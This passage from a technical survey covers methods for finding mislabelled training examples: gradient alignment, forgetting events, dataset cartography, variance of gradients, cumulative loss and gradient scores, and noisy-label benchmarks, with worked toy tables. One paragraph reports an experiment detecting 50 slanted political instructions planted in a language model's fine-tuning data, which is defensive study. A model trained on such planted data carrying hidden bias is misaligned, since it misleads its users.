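| ConvNeXt, 0% | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, 9% | 85.33 | 86.05 | 86.08 |
| ConvNeXt, 17% | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 |

GWA did about as well as a validation set that held out 10% of the data. Its advantage was never more than 0.75 points, and the three runs behind a single figure often differed by more than that. Some of the advantage may also come from training on the extra 10%.

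In a run that overfitted the human label errors, alignment (GWA) tracked generalisation, while the gradient norm tracked the fit to the training data. GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy, compared with 0.24 for the gradient norm. With training accuracy, the correlations were 0.56 for GWA and 0.90 for the gradient norm.

Hölzl and colleagues report that nearly all the images with negative alignment in CIFAR-10-N were mislabelled, and they show the lowest-scoring dogs and cars at three points in training as examples. In the original CIFAR-10, the images with negative alignment were mostly cluttered or hard to recognise. A negative score marks an example that conflicts with what the network has learned so far, and in cleaner data that is more often a difficult image than an error.

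GWA also complicates the use of weight-norm drift as a warning. The one-step formula for the norm implies that, to first order, positive alignment lengthens the weights. Under GWA, positive alignment for most examples is a sign that the network is learning well, but a monitor that treats growth in the last layer's weight norm as a symptom of bad data would flag it.

Theory supports treating a rising weight norm as a good sign when the data are clean, since a classifier's weights grow without limit on data it can separate perfectly. But memorising mislabelled examples eventually raises the norm too. To interpret a rise, one would need to know which examples caused it and whether the network could predict their labels before it began to fit them individually.

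## How unstable an example's updates are over training

The gradient of a mislabelled example grows and then fades during training, so a single measurement depends heavily on when it is taken. Several methods instead measure each example many times and score how much the measurements fluctuate, on the theory that a network learns hard or mislabelled examples less smoothly than easy ones. The theory holds for only part of training, because a network gets a mislabelled example wrong fairly consistently until it begins to memorise the wrong label.

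### Four measures of fluctuation

The simplest measure uses the probability that the model gives to an example's assigned label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record this probability at the end of each of E epochs and compute its mean and standard deviation, which they call confidence and variability:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

σ = √( ((p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²) / E )

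"Dataset Cartography" plotted every example of four language datasets by confidence and variability. Most examples had high confidence and low variability, a smaller group was low on both, and a third group had high variability. The paper calls the third group "ambiguous", meaning that the model's predictions fluctuated during training, not that people disagreed about the label. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, some of which have several human labels, annotators agreed more on examples with higher confidence. Variability added little information about their agreement once confidence was known.

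*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts how often the network classifies an example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next, and calls each such change a forgetting event. Checking every example after every step would take too much computation, so the paper checks an example only when it comes up in a batch, which gives a lower bound on the true count. An example that the network never gets right has no forgetting events, but the paper ranks it as if the network had forgotten it infinitely often. Mislabelled examples that the network never gets right therefore receive the highest possible score.

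Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, work with a different gradient from the one that updates the weights. They take the raw score of the labelled class and compute how fast it changes with each pixel of the image, at K checkpoints (saved copies of the network). If Sₜ is this rate for one pixel at checkpoint t and S̄ is its mean over the checkpoints, the score is

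VoG = average over all pixels of (1/√K) × Σₜ (Sₜ − S̄)²

They then subtract the class's mean VoG from each image's VoG and divide by the class's standard deviation. The factor 1/√K is the same for every image, so it does not affect the ranking.

In a classifier with only a softmax layer, the score of class c is w꜀ · x and its gradient with respect to the input is w꜀. Every image with the same label would then have the same VoG, whether the label was right or wrong. Differences in VoG between images with the same label therefore come from the nonlinear layers before the softmax. According to George and colleagues, those layers might respond to label errors because fitting a wrong label among many correct ones requires a narrow spike in the network's output, and the output changes quickly with the input around a spike.

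The fourth measure counts only the part of an example's push that goes the same way as the network. In Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Spanning Training Progress*, this is the first step of a method called temporal dual-depth scoring. One epoch moves the weights by about −ηG, where G is the sum of all the per-example gradients. The projection of example i's gradient gᵢ on this direction is proportional to gᵢ · G, and to first order

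gᵢ · G ≈ (loss of i before the epoch − loss of i after it) / η

The loss change is available without computing any per-example gradients. Zhang, Du and colleagues then replace it with a quantity that uses the probabilities of all the classes. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of class j before and after epoch t, it is

Dₜ = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

The instability score is Σₜ (Dₜ − D̄)² over a window of epochs, usually ten, combined with earlier windows in a running average. The assigned label does not appear in Dₜ, so it affects the score only through its effect on training.

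### Three examples over four epochs

The next table shows the measures for three invented examples from a two-class task. It leaves out VoG, which needs the pixels. The last column is the sum of (Dₜ − D̄)² over the three changes between epochs.

| Example | Probability of the assigned label | Mean | Standard deviation | Forgetting events | Variability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0 (never learned) | below 0.001 |
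| Borderline | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Rare but correct | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.06 |

The mislabelled example is by far the most stable, so someone who checked the least stable examples first would reach it last. It can be identified by its low mean, because the network has learned the true class and keeps predicting it instead of the given label. High fluctuation identifies the borderline example, for which the network's prediction keeps changing, and the rare example, which the network learns late.

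The measures also rank the other two examples differently. The standard deviation is highest for the rare example, because its probability covers the widest range, while the variability of D is highest for the borderline one. The rare example has no forgetting events, because the network never misclassifies it after learning it, so it counts as "unforgettable" along with the easiest examples in the dataset.

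### Early learning and memorisation

How steady a mislabelled example's updates are depends on the order in which networks learn. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes this order to gradients. The gradients of correctly labelled examples in a class push the weights in similar directions and add up, while those of mislabelled examples are inconsistent and partly cancel.

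The two-truck model shows how much learning speeds can differ. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the trucks' shared error by 0.9 and the difference between their errors by 0.999. The shared error therefore halves about every 7 steps, and the difference about every 700. Fitting a label that contradicts a near-identical neighbour's requires reducing that difference, so it is slow. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes a similar result for deep networks without nonlinear layers, which learn the strongest links between inputs and outputs first and fit noise late in training.

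Memorisation takes over because the gradients of correctly labelled examples become small once the network predicts them well, while those of mislabelled examples stay large. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) tracks this change in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, by sorting the predictions for mislabelled images into the true class, the wrong label and any other class. The paper's method adds a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones. Without that term, the running average eventually fitted the wrong labels. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes the method's aim as keeping the gradients of correctly labelled examples large while preventing those of mislabelled ones from dominating.

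Suppose the network trains on the three examples for four more epochs and memorises the wrong label. The probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98 for the mislabelled example, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for the borderline example, and 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the rare example. The table shows the standard deviation over three windows.

| Example | Epochs 1–4 | Epochs 5–8 | Epochs 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
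| Mislabelled | 0.004 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Borderline | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Rare but correct | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The mislabelled example is the most stable of the three in the first window and the least stable in the second. George and colleagues describe a large spread between checkpoints as a sign of a wrong label, which holds here only in the second window. Over all eight epochs, the mislabelled example has the largest spread, but only slightly, because learning a rare example late and memorising a wrong label produce almost the same curve, shifted by a few epochs. After memorisation, all three examples would be stable again.

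In real datasets, a network memorises different wrong labels at different times. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, most of the memorising took place over about 20 epochs, so a ten-epoch window in that period would have caught some wrong labels before the network memorised them, some while it was doing so and some afterwards.

The order of learning is also not universal, since grokking reverses it. An instability score that relies on early learning would be unreliable there.

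### Where wrong labels landed in experiments

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how well confidence and variability each detect mislabelled examples in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model must choose which of two people or things fills a gap. They flipped 1% of the labels, retrained RoBERTa-large (a language model) and fitted a simple classifier to tell flipped from unflipped examples, using equal numbers of each. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged examples that are errors, was 100% with confidence alone and 70% with variability alone. Variability alone was hardly useful, since flagging every example in a balanced set would give an F1 of 67%.

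The perfect score for confidence probably overstates how well it works on natural errors, because the researchers flipped only labels that the model had found easy to learn. They therefore ran the classifier on the original data, where it flagged 31 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of more than 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. On WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. Because these figures combine mislabelled and ambiguous examples, they do not show how many of the flagged examples were outright errors.

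Forgetting seems to give the opposite result. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the most forgotten images were mislabelled and that no mislabelled image was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels. But the networks trained for 200 epochs, long enough to memorise wrong labels, forget them and relearn them. A score taken over the whole run measures this forgetting and relearning, not the steady early phase.

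Forgetting does not show why an example is difficult. When Toneva and colleagues left the labels alone and added heavy random noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the distribution of forgetting events resembled the one for wrong labels. In the unaltered dataset, the most forgotten images had uncommon features, such as a truck against a brown background. Forgetting is also a poor substitute for the memorisation score, because Ravikumar and colleagues found in 2025 that the two are only weakly correlated. Work on second-split forgetting instead measures how soon a network forgets an example after training moves on to different data.

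Agarwal and colleagues found that the relationship between VoG and error reverses during training. They computed VoG for test images from the first three epochs and again from the last three. In the first three epochs, the network classified high-VoG images most accurately, because the easy examples were driving the changes. In the last three, high-VoG images had the highest error rates. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the early pattern appeared only when they lowered the learning rate for the early stage to 0.001, which suggests that at the usual rate the network passed through that phase within three epochs.

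They also shuffled 20% of the labels and computed VoG over all of training. The difference in VoG between images with shuffled labels and the rest was statistically significant, but with 50,000 images even a small difference would be.

| Dataset | Mean VoG, correct labels | Mean VoG, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 (standard deviation 0.54) | 0.85 (0.75) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 (0.46) | 0.82 (0.71) |

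If the scores followed normal distributions, these figures would give an AUROC of about 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on CIFAR-100. This is a rough estimate, because the scores are never negative and their standard deviations are nearly as large as their means, so they cannot be exactly normal. It still suggests that VoG is a weak detector of wrong labels, though it may still be useful for finding unusual images. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) later adapted VoG to text, using word embeddings in place of pixels.

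Removing data gives indirect evidence about which examples a score ranks as unstable. Zhang, Du and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the CIFAR-100 images. For each score, they then removed the 30% of images ranked least important by that score and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest. Training on the full noisy dataset gave 65.48% accuracy.

| Images kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 70% | 62.17% |
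| The most forgotten | 58.75% |
| Those whose label probability varied most | 52.99% |
| Those with the highest temporal dual-depth score | 65.15% |

Keeping the images whose label probability varied most worked much worse than keeping a random selection. This is probably because a wrong label's probability climbs from near 0 to near 1 as the network memorises it, so its variance over a full run is among the largest in the dataset. The dual-depth score avoided this problem, perhaps because its short windows cover only part of the climb. The comparison somewhat favours the dual-depth score, since Zhang, Du and colleagues tuned its windows for each share of removed data and gave higher-scoring images more weight in the retraining.

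Whether a mislabelled example looks steadily hard early in training also depends on whether difficulty is measured by probability or by loss. *DiscrimLoss* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) adjusts each example's weight in the loss according to how hard the example is. In training on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, the weights of mislabelled examples fluctuated more than those of correct ones. Such weights follow the loss, which magnifies small changes in low probabilities. If the probability of a wrong label falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the loss rises by 1.6. If the probability of a correct label rises by the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.94, the loss falls by only 0.04.

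Wu and colleagues treat this fluctuation as a nuisance. They smooth each example's loss over time and damp the weight updates in the first epochs, because in a single epoch a mislabelled example may have the same weight as a correct one. Their method first separates easy examples from the rest, and only later in training tries to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones.

### Epochs, seeds, architectures and optimisers

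An instability score is useful only if another run would give a similar score. Toneva and colleagues found that their ranking had settled after about 75 of 200 epochs, and they considered 25 epochs enough for a reasonable approximation. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability from a shortened run correlated well with variability from a full one.

Scores from a single epoch are less reliable. Zhang, Du and colleagues chose the top 10% of CIFAR-10 images by EL2N (the length of the prediction error) at epoch 10 and again at epoch 100, and the two subsets clearly differed. The best period for computing their own score also depended on how much data they removed. On CIFAR-100, the score worked best with readings up to epoch 90 of 200 when removing 30% of the data, but only up to epoch 10 when removing 90%. They explain that networks learn easy features first, so a small subset should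 consist of examples that matter early.

Different random seeds change the scores only moderately. Between single runs, the number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 0.892. Between the totals of two separate groups of five runs, the correlation was 0.976. This is what one would expect if each run's count were a fixed value for the image plus independent error, since the correlation between averages of n runs is then

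nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between single runs. With r = 0.892 and n = 5, the formula gives 0.976. For confidence and variability on WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.75 between seeds, so averaging five runs should raise it to about 0.94.

Agarwal and colleagues report that VoG hardly varied between ten random starts on CIFAR-10, with an average standard deviation of about 4 billionths. That figure is hard to compare with the scores in their label-shuffling experiment, which average 0.62, unless the two use the same scale. Their plots show only that five networks had similar error rates at each level of VoG, which could happen even if individual images moved between levels from one network to another.

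Architecture affects where individual examples fall on a map more than it affects the map's overall shape. Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps with several models, including a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The maps had similar shapes, but the regions were less distinct for weaker models, and an example could fall in different regions for different models. Toneva and colleagues found reasonably strong agreement between a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on which images were unforgettable.

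The ResNet-18 ranking was also useful for choosing data for a WideResNet, a larger network. Removing 30% of the images caused almost no loss of accuracy, even though the networks differed in both architecture and optimiser, with ResNet-18 trained by stochastic gradient descent and the WideResNet by Adam. But the test removes the easiest images, on which networks agree most, so it gives little evidence about whether two networks would flag the same wrong labels.

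Even a reproducible score for each example does not describe the dataset as a whole. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) makes this point about confidence and variability, and proposes a measure of difficulty for the whole dataset.

### Unstable examples and unstable estimates

An example can be unstable because its predictions swing back and forth within a run or because its score changes from one run to the next. Suppose the borderline example's probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 in one run and 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 in another. The standard deviation is 0.25 both times, so this score is stable across runs even though the predictions swing within each run. A score taken only at epoch 3 would be 0.3 in the first run and 0.8 in the second. Averaging the two curves before computing the standard deviation would give 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45, with a standard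 deviation of only 0.05. Averaging the scores instead of the curves therefore reduces the error without hiding the instability.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *F-INE* that estimates of influence can be unstable. They trained a network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. Existing methods gave one of these images a high influence when it came earlier and a much lower one when it came later. Someone who deleted images based on one run might therefore delete different ones based on another.

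Averaging many runs reduces this error but hides how much an example's effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two training examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and deleting the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Their average effects are the same, but somebody who trains once should delete the first, and somebody who trains many networks and keeps the best should delete the second.

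Their alternative treats influence as a statistical test. Suppose that one trains many networks with the example and many without it, and records the loss on a test input each time. The more easily a test can tell the two sets of losses apart, the more influential the example is. If α is the rate at which the test wrongly concludes that the example was absent, and β is the rate at which it wrongly concludes that it was present, the influence is

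μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. Error rates of 5% and 20% give an influence of about 2.5, and a test no better than guessing gives 0. Panda and colleagues prove that a single number is enough when training consists of many similar small steps, for the same reason that sums of many random quantities tend towards a normal distribution.

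The f-INE algorithm estimates μ from one run. After each epoch, it compares the gradient of the test input's loss with the gradients of a random batch, once with the example added and once without it. It subtracts the same measurement taken on a second network to remove trends the readings share. The fluctuation between epochs provides the two distributions the test needs. This assumes that variation within a run resembles variation between runs, although successive epochs of one run are not fully independent.

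Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 instructions with slanted answers about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The first 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarity over checkpoints. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than those of LESS, relative to their means. LESS gave one slanted instruction a score of 0.04 because the average similarity was nearly the same with and without it. But similarity was unusually high at a few checkpoints, and f-INE gave the instruction a score of 2.64.

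Steadier estimates helped much less with finding wrong labels. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the MNIST images and ranked all the images by self-influence. f-INE found only 0.05% more of the errors than TracIn, an older method that adds up gradient similarities over training, though it beat influence functions by 3.83%. On this fairly easy dataset, the wrong labels already stood out in TracIn's sum, and accounting for the fluctuation around it added almost nothing.

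## Signals summed over training, and how well they find wrong labels

Until a network memorises a wrong label, it keeps predicting some other class, so the example's loss stays high. Several methods therefore add up the disagreement between prediction and label over a whole run instead of measuring how much it fluctuates. These methods find randomly flipped labels almost perfectly, but on errors from real datasets, the best of them miss between an eighth and a third of the wrong labels, even when they flag as many examples as there are errors.

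### What adding up removes

Suppose wrong labels score 1 point higher than correct ones on average, and every score in every epoch includes random variation with a standard deviation of 1. One epoch's scores would give an AUROC of 0.76. If the variation is independent from one epoch to the next, averaging ten epochs divides its standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2, and the AUROC rises to 0.99.

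Averaging over epochs cannot remove all of this variation, however, because rare and ambiguous examples have a high loss in most epochs. If half of the variance comes from lasting differences between examples, ten epochs give an AUROC of 0.83, and more epochs cannot raise it above 0.84. Summing therefore helps to separate hard examples from easy ones much more than it helps to separate wrong labels from correct but difficult ones.

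A sum also removes the need to choose the right epoch. The loss in the last epoch can't identify wrong labels that the network has already memorised, but the sum still includes their high losses from earlier epochs.

### Loss, margin and signed entropy

The simplest sum uses the loss itself. The cumulative sample loss (CSL) of example i, which Ravikumar and colleagues proposed in 2025, is

CSL(i) = ℓᵢ(w₀) + ℓᵢ(w₁) + ℓᵢ(w₂) + …

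where ℓᵢ(wₜ) is the example's loss after t steps. Ordinary training computes these losses anyway, so the score adds no overhead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* records the loss once per epoch and takes the mean, which ranks examples in the same way as a sum over epochs.

The area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the raw class scores. If z is the network's list of raw scores in an epoch, then

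AUM(i) = average over epochs of (z of the assigned label − largest z of any other class)

The margin is positive when the network predicts the assigned label and negative when it predicts another class.

The most recent of the three is the signed entropy integral (SEI), from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. SEI adds it up with a sign:

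SEI(i) = Σₜ ±Hₜ, with Hₜ = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

The sign is plus if the predicted class in epoch t matches the label and minus if it does not.

The table gives the three sums over all eight epochs for the invented two-class examples from the discussion of instability. By the end, the network has memorised the wrong label. A tie between the classes counts as zero in the SEI column.

| Example | Loss in last epoch | Summed loss | Average margin | SEI |
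|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 0.02 | 14.9 | −0.96 | −0.72 |
| Borderline | 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Rare but correct | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.74 | 0.66 |

In the last epoch, the mislabelled example's loss is between those of the other two examples. It is the most suspicious example by all three sums, although the standard deviation over the same eight epochs barely distinguished it from the rare example.

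Training for longer can change the average margin much more than the summed loss. Suppose training continues for eight more epochs in which the network gives every example's assigned label a probability of 0.99. The summed losses hardly change, but the mislabelled example's average margin rises to 1.8. The ranking stays the same, but a negative average margin no longer identifies the wrong label.

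Two examples can also have the same loss but different margins. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives the labels of two images a probability of 0.3 each. For the first image, it gives one other class 0.6. For the second, it spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over the other 99 classes. Both images have a loss of 1.2, but their margins are −0.69 and 3.7. Only the margin shows that the network prefers a particular other class for the first image, as it usually does when a label is wrong.

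A weakness of SEI is that an epoch adds almost nothing to the score when the network confidently predicts a different label, because the entropy is then close to zero. With two classes, an epoch contributes −0.20 if the given label has a probability of 0.05 and −0.61 if it has a probability of 0.3. The method therefore relies on mislabelled images keeping a fairly high entropy throughout training, which Li and colleagues observed in photographs of skin lesions and retinas.

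The tests support using both the sign and the sum. On the skin images, with 30% of the labels changed to classes that a trained network tends to confuse, SEI reached an F1 score of 67%. Entropy without the sign reached 50%, and signed entropy from the last epoch alone reached 52%. Flagging every image would have given 46%, only a little below the single-epoch score.

### How the summed loss relates to memorisation

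Ravikumar and colleagues proved that, on average over a group of examples,

memorisation score ≤ (CSL + β − ξ) / L

where L is the largest possible loss, ξ is an offset, and β limits how much the loss on any example can change when one example is left out of training. A group of examples with a low summed loss therefore cannot be highly memorised on average. The theorem says nothing about a single example, and it does not show that examples with a high summed loss are memorised.

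Some of the theorem's assumptions fit real training poorly. It assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded. The 2025 paper extends the result to cover cross-entropy. The β assumption is a poor fit when a network memorises examples. If leaving out an example lowers the probability of its label from 0.98 to 0.05, its loss rises from 0.02 to 3.0, so β must be at least 2.98 and the bound is almost too loose to be informative. A second version of the theorem drops β and assumes instead that an untrained network's loss on an example is, on average, at least as high as that of a network trained without the example.

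The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. On CIFAR-100, CSL correlated at 0.79 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores, compared with 0.59 for forgetting events and 0.17 for the loss at the end of training. Among the 5,000 most memorised images, the correlation was only 0.40. CSL therefore separates memorised images from ordinary ones well, but it ranks the most memorised ones, where label errors are concentrated, much less reliably.

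### The input gradient and the weight norm

In 2026, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, replaced the loss with the input gradient, which is the rate at which an example's loss changes with each number in its input, such as each pixel of an image. Papernotes' *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives the cumulative sample gradient (CSG) as a sum of squared lengths:

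CSG(i) = Σₜ ‖∇ₓℓᵢ(wₜ)‖²

The backward pass that computes the weight gradients also produces the input gradient, with almost no extra computation. The input gradient also links the signals for single examples to the weight norm.

The link comes from the first layer. Suppose that this layer computes a = Wx, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The gradient for the layer's weights is δxᵀ, whose length is ‖δ‖ × ‖x‖. The input gradient is Wᵀδ, whose length is at most ‖W‖ × ‖δ‖. Substituting for ‖δ‖ gives

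‖∇ₓℓ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖∇_Wℓ‖ / ‖x‖

Ravikumar and colleagues proved a version for batches in 2025. According to Papernotes, the 2026 version uses the norm of all the weights, which is at least as large as that of the first layer.

The earlier model with weights (3, 4), input (1, −1) and the mistyped label 9 illustrates the relation. The error is −10, so the weight gradient is (−10, 10), which has length 14.1. The input gradient is −10 × (3, 4), which has length 50. The bound is 5 × 14.1 / 1.41, which is also 50. With the same error, weights twice as long would double the length of the input gradient.

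In larger networks, the input gradient may never come close to its upper bound. Batch normalisation after the first layer weakens the link further, because that layer's gradient then shrinks as its weights grow, so growth in the norm alone does not raise the bound. The derivation also assumes that each weight multiplies only one input value. In a convolutional layer, each weight multiplies many, and their contributions to its gradient can cancel while the input gradient stays large.

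### Stopping at the peak of the weight norm

Ravikumar and colleagues observed that the input gradients and the weight norm both rise during training, peak at about the same time and then decline. They propose stopping training when the weight norm peaks, which needs no validation set. Papernotes reports that this peak coincided with the first minimum of the validation loss, before the loss rose and later fell again. It explains the peak by saying that fitting the data pushes the norm up, while weight decay and a tendency of gradient descent to favour small weights pull it down.

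A model with one weight shows why the input gradient should peak but the weight norm need not. Let the prediction be w times an input of 1, with logistic loss and a positive label. The input gradient has length w/(1 + e^w), which is 0 when w is 0, rises to a maximum of 0.28 when w is about 1.3, and falls to 0.015 when w reaches 6. Without weight decay, the weight keeps growing, as weights do on any data that a classifier can separate perfectly, so the norm has no peak.

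The rule therefore depends on the training settings. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that, without a penalty on the squared weights, the norm can keep rising after memorisation without harming accuracy on new data. In a layer that starts above its equilibrium norm, the norm peaks at the first step. With an optimiser such as MuonH, which keeps the norms of most weight matrices fixed, there is hardly any peak. A falling norm does not prove learning either. With large starting weights and weak decay, the same paper reported that test error changed as the norm fell, even on a problem with no solution that generalises.

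Stopping at the peak can also reduce accuracy considerably. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Papernotes reports 63.1% accuracy at the peak and 74.9% at the end of training. The validation loss and the accuracy can favour different stopping points, because the loss heavily penalises a few confident mistakes while accuracy counts every mistake equally. The network had memorised less at the peak, where a test that guesses whether an image was in the training set had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.85 at the end. Hölzl and colleagues' alignment rule, which also needs no validation set, came within about a point of ordinary early stopping on CIFAR-10, so avoiding a validation set does not have to reduce accuracy as much as stopping at the weight-norm peak did.

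The loss of accuracy matters less if the stopped network is used only to score the data. One can train a network to the peak, which takes 10 to 30% of the usual epochs, record the scores, and then train a separate network in full.

Two theorems give upper bounds on the average CSG over examples. The first bound is a constant times the learning time plus another constant, where the learning time is how long the average squared input gradient takes to fall below a threshold. The second bound is of the order of the memorisation score, so a group with a high CSG must be substantially memorised, provided that the constants are not too large. The theorem for the summed loss gives a bound in the opposite direction. Besides the bounded loss and the β assumption, the proofs require the gradient to change smoothly with the weights and the first layer to have no residual connection, a shortcut that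 adds a layer's input to its output.

The table shows how closely several scores correlate with the memorisation scores. The figures for CSG and for a variant that sums the loss only until the peak come from Papernotes.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Forgetting events | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| CSG | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Summed loss until the norm peaks | 0.77 | 0.62 |
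| Summed loss over the whole run | 0.79 | 0.64 |

CSG follows memorisation slightly less closely than the summed loss (CSL), but it detects flipped labels at least as well. With 30% of the CIFAR-100 labels flipped at random, its AUROC was 0.994, against 0.990 for CSL. Summing the loss only up to the peak gave an AUROC of 0.847, despite a higher correlation with the memorisation scores. A score that agrees well with memorisation on clean data can therefore still be a worse detector when many labels are wrong.

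### Random flips and real errors

Near-perfect AUROCs are common when experimenters flip labels at random. Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) found that CSL scored between 0.985 and 0.990 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 1 to 10% of the labels flipped. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) make a more demanding comparison because they include datasets with real errors and measure how many wrong labels each method leaves behind.

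They describe a detector by three choices: whether the network that scores an example has trained on it, how the method measures disagreement with the label, and how it combines these measurements across epochs. This let them change one choice at a time and gave them eight combinations nobody had tried. Each detector flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, and its score is the share of wrong labels it misses. Flagging examples at random would miss 80% of the wrong labels when 20% of labels are wrong and 60% when 40% are wrong, so only results at similar noise levels are comparable.

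The next table shows the percentage of wrong labels missed. In pair flips, all mislabelled examples from a class get the same wrong label. CIFAR-10N has human labels, and Clothing1M and Food-101N contain web images. The last column averages the predicted probabilities over the epochs before taking the margin, so one epoch with an extreme margin cannot dominate the score.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Loss in last epoch | Average loss | Average margin (AUM) | Margin of averaged probabilities |
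|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips, 20% | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, pair flips, 20% | 13 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100, random flips, 20% | 13 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, pair flips, 20% | 49 | 47 | 22 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% | 34 | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% | 16 | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32 | 32 | 29 | 28 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 44 | 36 | 38 | 35 |

With 20% random flips, every method in the table finds at least 87% of the wrong labels. On Food-101N, which has a similar share of errors, the best method finds 65%. The choice of disagreement measure matters little for random flips but a great deal for pair flips, where the loss misses more than twice as many errors in CIFAR-100 as the margin. Pickler and colleagues explain that the margin compares the label with its strongest competitor, which for a pair flip is usually the true class.

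The benefit of summing depended on how much the network had memorised. On a set of motion-sensor readings with 20% of the labels randomly flipped, the loss in the last epoch missed 34% of the errors, while the average loss over training missed 5%. When Pickler and colleagues used checked labels for 10% of the data to pick a better final epoch, the loss from that single epoch missed only about 4%. Summing therefore found about as many errors as stopping at a well-chosen epoch, without needing any checked labels.

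Scoring each example with a network that had not trained on it usually made the results worse, even though it should prevent memorisation altogether. The average margin missed 19% of the CIFAR-10 pair flips with this scheme, compared with 8% without it. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this is because each network trains on less data and because scores from different networks may not be on the same scale, but they did not test either explanation.

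The benchmark's results also cast doubt on one baseline in the 2025 tests. Ravikumar and colleagues report that the first epoch in which the network predicts an example's label detects errors no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.53. In the benchmark, the same rule did far better than chance, missing only 19% of the randomly flipped labels in CIFAR-10 and 13% in CIFAR-100. CSL's lead over that rule is therefore probably smaller than the AUROCs suggest.

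### Why real errors are harder to find

Real labelling errors tend to occur on the same kinds of input, so a network can learn them as a pattern. Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains 100 similar photographs of a fluffy dog, and 60 of them are labelled wrongly. If the errors are random, each of the nine other classes gets about seven photographs, and "dog" is the most common label, with 40. The network learns "dog" and finds the errors hard to fit. If annotators instead mistook the breed for a cat, all 60 wrong labels are "cat". The network then learns "cat", and a detector flags the 40 correct labels.

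This happened in Clothing1M, where one class in the benchmark's subset had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better than chance on that class. Labels from automatic rules cause the same problem. If a rule marks every message containing the word "free" as spam, the network can learn the rule, and the messages it mislabels will have a low loss.

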